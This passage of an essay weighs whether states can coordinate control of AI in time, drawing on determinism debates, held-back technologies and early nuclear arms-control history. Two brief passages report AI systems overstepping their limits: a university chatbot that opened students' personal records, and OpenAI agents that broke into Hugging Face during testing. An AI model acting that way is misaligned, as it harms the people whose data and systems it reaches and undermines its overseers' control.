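The process he describes resembles natural selection. When a new technology appears, many groups can ignore it. But if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. This explains more than Ellul's account because it applies even if everybody dislikes the technology.

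The podcast's main example is Japan, which had deliberately limited its technological development for centuries. In 1853, US Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Tokyo Bay with steam-powered warships, and the Americans used their military superiority to force Japan to open to trade. Within fifteen years, the Meiji Restoration had overthrown the old government, and Japan was racing to catch up.

Japan's experience is strong evidence that one country cannot hold back alone for ever, since its policy lasted only until a much stronger navy arrived. It provides little evidence about whether rivals can hold back together, because Japan had no agreement with the industrial powers to limit what they built. Japan also kept some choice about how to industrialise. Winner observes that its tools and working arrangements reflect its own traditions and differ from those that do the same jobs in Italy or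 the United States.

Dafoe thinks competition may fix the broad pattern, but people can influence who develops a technology, how they do it and what they use it for first. Such choices can last. Paris still has the long, straight boulevards that planners laid out partly to let cavalry reach riots quickly.

He also warns reformers that a system may resist change as strongly as they push for it. The German and Japanese economies returned to their earlier growth paths less than a decade after the devastation of the Second World War. He therefore advises people to work where they can have a lasting effect. For AI, he recommends international governance, which would be pointless if competition always defeated it.

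### What will eventually exist

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is narrower than the pure determinism it can resemble. It holds only as long as research continues, and it covers "important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide, such as flight, rather than particular machines.

Sandberg explains why the conjecture has to be about capabilities. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so people will never build most of them, including some fairly simple ones. The conjecture is therefore about whether an advanced civilisation could get a capability if it wanted to, and a small group within it wanting the capability may be enough.

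The conjecture does not specify when technologies arrive or in what order. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and most of it went unbuilt until 1991, although Sandberg notes that engineers in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. A world that had built the machine in 1830 would fit the conjecture just as well as ours. Sandberg also imagines a world that developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, and so might have had settlements beyond Earth before anyone could fight a nuclear war.

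The conjecture covers the whole future, so no delay is evidence against it. A technology that people have avoided for a thousand years might still arrive in the next thousand. For the same reason, the conjecture doesn't show that delay is useless, since a thousand years without a dangerous weapon would greatly benefit the people alive during them. It also doesn't establish who will hold a capability or whether anyone will be free to use it.

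Sandberg himself takes the conjecture as a reason to coordinate. He thinks a system of so many people is hard to redirect and that any large group will contain a few who ignore the rules, but he does not think technology is autonomous. If he is right, people should use the time a treaty gains to prepare for living with the technology.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace questions how strong the competitive pressure is. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have restricted nuclear power. Grace thinks altering the genes of human babies would make a country more competitive, yet hardly anyone tries it, and countries have avoided it without any explicit agreement. A scientist in China who did it went to prison. Grace concludes that people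 make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces against those choices are "feebler than commonly thought".

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts rough values on three cases. AI Impacts is the research group that published Grace's essay.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | Large countries, global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that had to come first |
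| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents gave warnings |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid | Ethics boards answer for harm to volunteers more than for deaths caused by delay |

The estimates are very uncertain, but even the lowest are large. A technology can still be very valuable to the world without giving anyone an advantage over a rival. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, and a member of an ethics board gains nothing from the lives that a faster trial would save. Dafoe's process needs a rival who pulls ahead, and most of these cases lack one. Genetically altering babies is a better test of his process, though the advantage would take a generation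 to appear.

Grace's example of penicillin has a different weakness. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was trying to hold penicillin back, so the delay shows that people can ignore a huge incentive for years, but not that they can deliberately resist one.

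In reply to cases like Grace's, the determinist paper *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job for nearly the same price. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.) The paper adds that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage. It argues that the true test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit them. A reader's comment on the forum post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly argues that governments will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than they did for nuclear power, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

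How quickly the advantage grows matters a great deal. Suppose ten countries have equal economies. Nine refuse a technology and grow by 2 percent a year, while the tenth adopts it and grows faster.

| Growth of the country that adopts | Years until its economy equals the other nine combined |
|---|---|
| 2.1 percent | about 2,240 |
| 5 percent | 76 |
| 30 percent | 9 |

The numbers are invented, and a military advantage could be decisive much sooner. But the numbers show why the world can leave cloning alone without much effort and might not be able to do the same with AI. They also show that strong competition shortens the window for the nine countries to persuade the tenth, and that the nine cannot simply wait. If they succeed, the pressure on all ten disappears.

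Simultaneous inventions also support the determinists. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the same process for making aluminium. So Heisenberg was probably right that one inventor's refusal seldom matters. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone, so its history cannot show what happens when people try to stop a technology.

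Barnett and colleagues concede that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They deny only that societies can give up a very advantageous one entirely. Coordinated control would mostly involve delay and regulation, so the window could still be open even if their claim is right.

They also have an interest in the conclusion. They write for a company that works on automating jobs, they think full automation is desirable, and they end by inviting engineers to help speed it up. An essay from the Cosmos Institute uses *technocalvinism* for the belief that technology is preordained and so nobody is to blame for accelerating its harmful forms. Having a motive does not make an argument wrong, but if people can delay a technology, those who hasten it are at least responsible for when it arrives.

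### Has anyone lost control of AI?

Control can also be possible for a time and then be lost, as happened with strong encryption. Barnett and colleagues note that the American government's efforts to restrict it collapsed within five years. Once people around the world had the code, the government could not have regained control by changing its policy.

The window for coordinated control of AI has closed only if people whom inspectors cannot find can already build or run catastrophically dangerous systems. That is hard to believe as long as developers need large data centres to train such systems, although some published models certainly cannot be recalled.

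A more common argument is that it is too late to stop because nobody will. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, says that any company or country would lose too much by stopping first, so a pause will probably not happen. This is a claim about what governments and companies are willing to do, and an accident could change their minds. If they had lost the ability to stop, an accident could not restore it.

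August, who audits AI systems, does not conclude that control is hopeless. She describes a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions but began opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it but kept no official record because no rule required one. She wants governments to make companies register their most advanced models before release, report incidents by a legal deadline and let independent auditors in during testing. A country could do all this during a race, but national laws would not slow a rival abroad, and they fall short of coordinated control.

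### Will humanity choose its future?

The remaining possibility is that control needs a kind of politics the world does not yet have. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers this over the very long run. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might be good and still count as evolutionary, because nobody decided on it.

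Assadi's historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers therefore became more numerous and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change. But nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide agreement to prevent it.

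Assadi sees three ways people today might escape competitive pressure. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Separate states could coordinate strongly enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islanders could before farming peoples had ships that could reach them.

If an evolutionary future will happen whenever all three are missing, his argument gives a minimum probability for it. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that no world government will form, a 70 percent chance that states will not coordinate strongly without one, and an 80 percent chance that defence will not dominate if both of those fail. The minimum is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45 percent. To bring it below 1 percent, someone who gave each of the three the same chance of appearing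 if the earlier ones had not would have to put that chance at about 79 percent. The figure is a minimum because a world government might form and still fail to use its power well. Assadi also leaves out the chance of extinction or an AI takeover, either of which would lower the figure.

The calculation is a fair reply to anyone who is sure that humanity will choose its future, but the individual probabilities are little more than guesses, and Assadi offers none of his own. Changes in world politics may also be more likely than they look. Assadi asks his readers to imagine living in the year 600 and predicting whether one state would ever rule the whole Middle East and North Africa. They would probably have compared the Byzantine and Persian empires and missed the rise of Islam.

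Coordination between states seems more promising to him than a world government, which might become a tyranny that nobody could escape. His example is Alanya in Turkey, where fishermen limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and each moved along by one every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishermen enforced these rules themselves.

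States find this harder, partly because they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises later. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and they consider dividing the disputed land 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The weaker country may refuse, because the other will be stronger once it has its share and may demand more. One remedy is for both sides to deposit large sums in advance, which a side forfeits if it breaks the agreement. A much more speculative remedy is for rivals to jointly build machines that enforce the treaty automatically.

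The second idea depends on each side trusting what the other has built. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear warhead inspection software that would look sound to experts but secretly give false results. The winning program accepted an object containing a tiny amount of nuclear material as a real weapon. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling bombs it still had. Better technology may help governments deceive each other as much as it helps them check each other's claims, and Assadi thinks it is too early to say which effect will be stronger.

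His question is also much larger than Russell's. To choose its whole future, humanity would have to restrain competition for as long as humanity lasts, and even a world government that survived for a million years would cover only a small part of that time. Rivals could fail to do that and still control one technology for several decades. For AI, an agreement between two governments might be enough at first. The essay *On Inevitability* points out that only the United States and China are really in the race. More countries would have to join as training became cheaper.

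## The case that there is no single deadline

A deadline makes sense only if people either have control of a technology or have lost it. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought people would have to keep gaining control little by little. He took the danger of nuclear war seriously, but he saw the bomb as one case of a larger problem that no single agreement could settle.

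### Von Neumann's small decisions

The larger problem was the size of the earth. Since the eighteenth century, faster machines had mostly let people do things over a larger area in the same time, because human reactions and habits still set the pace. This expansion absorbed the tensions that technology caused, but by 1955 there was little room left to expand. Nuclear weapons could decide a war before anyone had time to devise a defence.

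Von Neumann expected people to be able to control the climate within decades. He estimated that the dust from Krakatoa's 1883 eruption might have cooled the world by six degrees if it had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three. He also thought people could melt ice fields by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over them, for roughly what it had cost to build the railways. Doing this in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries, and the same knowledge would help both farmers and armies. He thought technology in general had both peaceful and military uses, and that the most useful techniques could also be the most destabilising.

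He called prohibition a "pseudosolution". Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long. Governments that tried to keep military science secret succeeded for perhaps five years, and he expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten years. A ban would also have to cover the whole world, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage. But an authority able to enforce such a ban could exist only if nations had already resolved their disputes. He also thought a ban was so contrary to the spirit of industrial civilisation that people would accept one only after the disasters they feared had happened.

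Von Neumann's point about authority is a serious problem for Russell, who wanted a world government to protect states that did not trust one another enough to create it. It is less of a problem for limited agreements, since two rivals can give up one weapon and still disagree about everything else. Even a five-year delay can be valuable if people use it to prepare, and von Neumann accepted that gaining a few years might matter for military secrets.

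He would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that the desire to abolish it would last. The revulsion that followed the First World War had faded within twenty years. Several times before, people had thought that war had become too destructive to fight, and had fought anyway.

For von Neumann, the remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought society would need new political forms, but that it was unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, because technology changes politics unpredictably and most early guesses about those changes are wrong. He could say only that people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence.

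Some of his own guesses were wrong too. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would use climate control as soon as they could. But large countries have held back from geoengineering, as AI Impacts noted, so people do not always use a powerful technique just because they can.

A bigger difficulty is that people have to make the right decisions. Suppose they face one crucial decision a year and get it right 99 percent of the time. If any mistake would be fatal, the chance of lasting fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If they can recover from nine mistakes in ten, the chance rises to 95 percent. Von Neumann's advice therefore suits technologies that are corrigible in Collingridge's sense. It is much riskier where a single step, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model, is irreversible.

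### Control after invention

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world profoundly but took decades. They reject technological determinism and think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

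The argument separates inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Electric power barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines. AI may be following a similar course. A study found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

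Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help warn a doctor who hasn't noticed the illness. The AI system AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because letting them learn by trial and error would cause crashes.

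If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people can still control a powerful model at many points after its invention. An employer can give the model access only to the files it needs. Engineers can make it stop automatically when something goes wrong, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. Auditors can test it before a hospital uses it, and regulators can withdraw a licence, as they did with the self-driving car company Cruise. In the model of the window, *E* would then be a series of dates, one for each use.

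This depends on AI never becoming so capable that such measures fail. Narayanan and Kapoor think people working with AI tools will stay close to the best possible performance at most tasks that matter. They predict, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction will be hard to test. They discount an experiment in which an AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. So an AI that raised more money than the best human fundraisers would not prove them wrong.

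They want governments to aim for *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, instead of *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely on email filters and secure browsers to stop the fraud. They think nonproliferation would fail anyway, because the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would make failures worse, because if thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

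One of their recommendations creates its own deadline. They favour publishing the weights of AI models to increase competition, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which matters most to rival states. They argue that careless use of AI mainly harms the country that allows it, so countries have little reason to compete in carelessness. They compare AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, did not cause an arms race. But if military advantage drives the United States and China, the comparison gives little reason to expect them to avoid one.

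### Their replies and the evidence from 2026

Some readers took a disappointing new OpenAI model in 2025 as support for the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor disagree because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities grow quickly. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same barriers would slow an AI that improved its own design, but concede in a note that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which each system builds a better one.

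The strongest disagreement with this view comes from the *AI 2027* team. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk, the team expects progress to accelerate rapidly at about the time AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed.

By 2026, people at Anthropic thought automated research was close. Jack Clark, a co-founder, came reluctantly to the view in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI research will be automated from end to end, and he thinks the future after that will be almost impossible to forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI but denies that this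 will produce a sudden leap. These are all forecasts, so they cannot yet settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong.

The economic evidence so far favours them. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted their account of the economy because American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But the same figures would also fit a rapid change that had not started yet. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates called for immediate preparation for the possibility of rapid change, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026).

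Thompson was less convinced about safety, and thought some AI might be dangerous enough for governments to stop companies selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They admit that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because a criminal can use AI without reorganising a company, and argue that safety depends on whether defenders can keep up. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have been far better than unaided people for years and are free to everyone, and that defenders have made them a core part of their work.

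Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions would gain a few months at most, because openly available models are only that far behind the best private ones. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions, but it also means that defenders have little time. If, to use invented numbers, criminals can download an equally capable model six months after a company announces one, and a hospital needs eighteen months to secure its systems, the hospital is exposed for a year. A restriction that gained three months would cut this to nine months, while a resilience programme that halved the hospital's preparation time would cut it to three. The programme helps more in this example, but only if somebody pays for it, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have done little so far. Each advance in AI would bring a new deadline for schools, power grids and other weak targets.

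Governments may also refuse to rely on resilience. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that worse attacks are coming and that governments will not tolerate wide access to models that can carry them out. He notes that the American administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 only after Anthropic showed that its safeguards would make the model refuse dangerous requests, and he thinks this approach cannot work for open-source models. The break-in also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will notice bad behaviour in low-stakes settings before they trust an AI with anything important, because these agents attacked a real company while OpenAI was still testing them.

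### Preparing before deciding

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to learn more about AI, hire more experts and protect whistleblowers, however AI develops. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make such preparations their whole strategy. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

The case starts from four assumptions. AI might cause a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what such AI could do, or how best to govern it. Its military importance will force governments to supervise it to some extent. And governments will need years to build the institutions to do that.

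Winter and Bullock want companies to report on their most capable models to the government and publish the less sensitive information, with independent auditors eventually checking these reports. Employees could report serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if nobody had broken a law. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, yet releasing a model like that to the public without warning would probably have been legal. Winter and Bullock also want governments to test models themselves, help companies protect their weights from spies, and recruit more experts than they currently need.

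Rules would have to be easy to update. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the limit, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster.

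Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money on these measures, because a 5 percent chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the cost many times over. This argument is persuasive only for measures that are very unlikely to do harm. A measure with a 5 percent chance of helping and a 5 percent chance of doing equal damage has no net expected benefit, even if it is free. They partly accept this, and leave new emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use them against its political opponents.

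Winter and Bullock concede that at least one kind of window exists. They write that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed." A late government could still act, though probably clumsily and harshly, which is a milder loss than passing the point of no return. In terms of the earlier model, they think *L* is long and want governments to finish most of it before *R*, without claiming to know *E*.

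In their advice on security, they go further and concede that a model can pass a point of no return. Once a foreign state has stolen the model's weights, the developer's home government can no longer decide who uses it, even if many other decisions remain open.

The strategy would not produce coordinated control by itself. Winter and Bullock want allies to share information, but they think a treaty banning frontier AI development is a bad idea and has no realistic chance in the near future. A government that followed their advice would be better able to join a treaty later because it would know what its own companies were doing, but its rivals would still need some way to check that it was complying.

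### Russell's forecast for 2000

A government that builds capacity it never needs wastes only money, but a failed forecast can make people doubt the next warning. In 1950 Russell considered three outcomes possible by 2000: extinction, collapse or a world government. Instead, rival states kept their nuclear weapons for fifty years without destroying one another.

Russell's exception for unforeseeable events does little to excuse his mistake. In 2021 the magazine UnHerd offered ten explanations for it, some of them jokes. One of the serious ones was deterrence, which could have been foreseen, since the Nobel laureates whose appeal Russell reprinted were already crediting it in 1955.

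Another explanation is that nuclear weapons spread more slowly than people feared. UnHerd suggests that most countries did not think an arsenal and the means to launch it were worth the trouble. Partial agreements helped too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that limiting the spread took a treaty, international inspectors and decades of diplomacy, and was possible partly because the enriched uranium needed for a bomb is hard to obtain. Governments managed this without the world authority that Russell thought essential.

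Luck also played a part. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Deterrence gives leaders a reason not to start a war deliberately, but it does not help much if they believe one has already begun. Deterrence may therefore have made a planned attack unlikely, while luck prevented an accidental war.

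Russell's forecast also implied a high level of danger. If he was 90 percent sure that one of his three outcomes would happen within fifty years, and thought the chance was the same each year, that yearly chance would be about 4.5 percent, because 0.955⁵⁰ is about 10 percent. If he also thought a world government unlikely, nearly all of that 4.5 percent would have been the chance of catastrophe.

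### What survival shows

The world has gone well beyond fifty years without such a catastrophe. The table shows how likely this would have been at different levels of risk, assuming the risk was the same every year.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of none in 50 years (1950–2000) | Chance of none in 76 years (1950–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 95 percent | 93 percent |
| 1 percent | 61 percent | 47 percent |
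| 2 percent | 36 percent | 22 percent |
| 5 percent | 8 percent | 2 percent |

Survival is good evidence against a high risk. Someone who in 1950 thought a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 percent and one of 5 percent equally likely should by 2000 have thought the lower figure about 89 percent likely. But survival tells us much less about whether the risk was moderate or very small. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally likely should have thought the lower figure only 61 percent likely by 2000. The difference matters because 1 percent a year means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a century, and 0.1 percent means about 10 percent.

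The risk may also have been very uneven. Ten years at an annual risk of 5 percent followed by forty at 0.5 percent would leave a 49 percent chance of survival, so fifty peaceful years could have included a dangerous decade. The table is therefore consistent with the view that AI is about to bring another such decade.

We can learn more about the risk of nuclear war from close calls than from the absence of war alone. Suppose there were ten alarms as serious as Petrov's in fifty years, and each had a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The risk would then have averaged about 1 percent a year, and the chance of getting through all ten would have been 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but historians can count the real alarms and study how each one ended.

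A deeper objection is that survival may not be evidence about the risk at all. People who look back will always find that they survived, however great the danger was, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to calculate the risk.

But a success can still be informative even if a failure could not have been observed. Suppose a patient knows that his surgeon is equally likely to be good, with a 99 percent survival rate, or bad, with a 50 percent survival rate. When he wakes up, he should think there is a 66 percent chance that the surgeon was good, even though he could never have observed his own death. People who accept the objection would answer that he should consider only what he could have observed, and that he therefore learns nothing from waking up. Philosophers' disagreement about this is hard to settle, so it is better not to rely too heavily on the table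 when estimating the risk of extinction.

The objection is much weaker against Russell's forecast as a whole, because people would probably have survived some of the disasters he had in mind. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe was 5 percent, made up of a 1 percent risk of extinction and a 4 percent risk of a collapse that left survivors. Over fifty years, the chance of avoiding extinction would be 61 percent, and the chance of avoiding any catastrophe would be 8 percent. So among histories in which people were still alive in 2000, only about 13 percent would have avoided a collapse. Our history would still be surprising, which makes a risk that high hard to believe.

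### Whether failed deadlines discredit new ones

The deadline Russell set in 1945 proved more accurate than the forecast he made in 1950, since the American nuclear monopoly ended within a few years. Governments missed whatever chance there was, yet by 2000 there had been no nuclear war. A window for control can close without disaster following soon afterwards, or at all, though people may then have to live with a danger they could once have removed.

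The failure of the 1950 forecast should nevertheless reduce our confidence in the reasoning behind it, as well as in its date. That reasoning was that armed rivals must soon either unite or perish. Suppose someone had given it an even chance of being sound, and had put the chance of one of Russell's three outcomes by 2000 at 90 percent if it was sound and 30 percent if it was not. When none of the outcomes happened, that person should have lowered the probability that the reasoning was sound from one half to one eighth.

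Some new deadlines deserve less doubt than Russell's. A claim that the United States and China must form a single AI authority or be destroyed closely resembles his, and most of what was wrong with his forecast applies to it too. Barnett's warning about limits on training compute is better founded, because researchers can already check how many chips companies are selling and how fast training is getting cheaper. It could still fail as Russell's did if people find methods of control that Barnett has not considered.

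Von Neumann was more cautious. He expected the crisis to grow far worse by 1980, but he thought it presumptuous to say whether war would come. He avoided Russell's mistake, but gave governments little help in deciding what to do first. A probability is more useful than either a fixed date or a refusal to give one. Christiano estimates a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. One year without it would do little to discredit his estimate, since he gives that outcome a two in three chance. If nobody slowed down and he repeated the estimate every year for five years without superintelligence arriving, people would have good reason to stop believing him, because his own figures would have implied only a 13 percent chance of that.

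## Whether rivals can agree in time

Nobody can check Christiano's forecast yet, but events have tested a similar one by some of the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) told the American government on 11 June that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States first revealed the bomb. They estimated that other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

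People predicted a window for control and roughly how long it would last, but governments still failed to use it. Yet rivals signed several treaties on nuclear and biological weapons after it had closed. The early failure may therefore have had more to do with what they were trying to agree on than with how long they had.

### The warnings before Hiroshima

The seven members of the Franck committee worked in Chicago for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), they met after a government committee concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

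Franck and colleagues argued that neither secrecy nor buying up uranium could preserve the American monopoly, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic science in 1940 and a country that covered a fifth of the world's land probably had uranium. Franck's group was less accurate about the weapon itself. They thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ten years away, but the one dropped on Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful.

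They wrote that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" and suggested two methods of control. Agents living at the mines could ration uranium so that no country had enough for bombs, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Or countries could mine as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound. That would take more trust, because a country with a large stock of purified material could quickly turn it into bombs if it left the agreement.

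The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control. The committee also argued that if such control was hopeless, the United States should keep the bomb secret for longer to delay the arms race.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had joined the project after escaping from occupied Denmark, thought there was even less time. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of two memoranda he wrote during the war. In July 1944 he urged President Roosevelt to raise the matter while the Soviet Union was still an ally and the bomb was unfinished. In March 1945 he added that a later approach might look like "an attempt at coercion". He thus set the deadline at the point when the United States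 could use the bomb as a threat, rather than when the Soviet Union got one. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impact, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that he had mainly made Roosevelt think he might be a security risk.

It is hard to know whether an earlier approach would have worked. Stalin had reports on the project from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for him. But according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, Stalin and his closest colleagues did not understand how important the bomb was until the United States used it. Stalin then told Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet work, to ask for whatever he liked. In the earlier model, *R* for the Soviet Union was August 1945. Stalin had little reason to make concessions over the bomb before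 then, and afterwards he wanted one of his own.

### Two plans in opposite order

The most detailed American plan came in March 1946, from a group of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that they first looked for a system of inspection but concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard while countries ran their own nuclear industries. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, which its operators might divert to bombs.

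They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Russell had proposed a similar authority in 1945, but with troops. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a national plant was for, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would be illegal. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A state that seized the plants on its territory would alert the others, which would still have plants on theirs.

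*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that the American atomic monopoly would weaken greatly within five to twenty years. It left the timetable for giving up the monopoly to diplomats, arguing that the order of the steps would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether it would work. It also reassured Americans that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition, because its plants would not have moved, which gave Soviet readers good reason for alarm.

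The financier Bernard Baruch turned the report into an official proposal and presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their right to veto such action in atomic matters. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

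Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Under his draft treaty, as described in the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, all states would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

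*The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, says neither side changed its position in the following six months. Stalin's cables suggest the Soviet side shifted slightly, at least in public. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. At the end of December the Commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further.

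### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The two governments disagreed about the order of the steps because each had to consider what would happen if the agreement collapsed halfway.

| Plan | What the United States would have after an early collapse | What the Soviet Union would have |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch: inspect first, disarm last | Its bombs and plants, and a survey of Soviet uranium | Some scientific information, but no bombs |
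| Gromyko: disarm first | No bombs, though it could make more | Its own bomb programme, largely hidden |

Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards: American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium deposits. He thought Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

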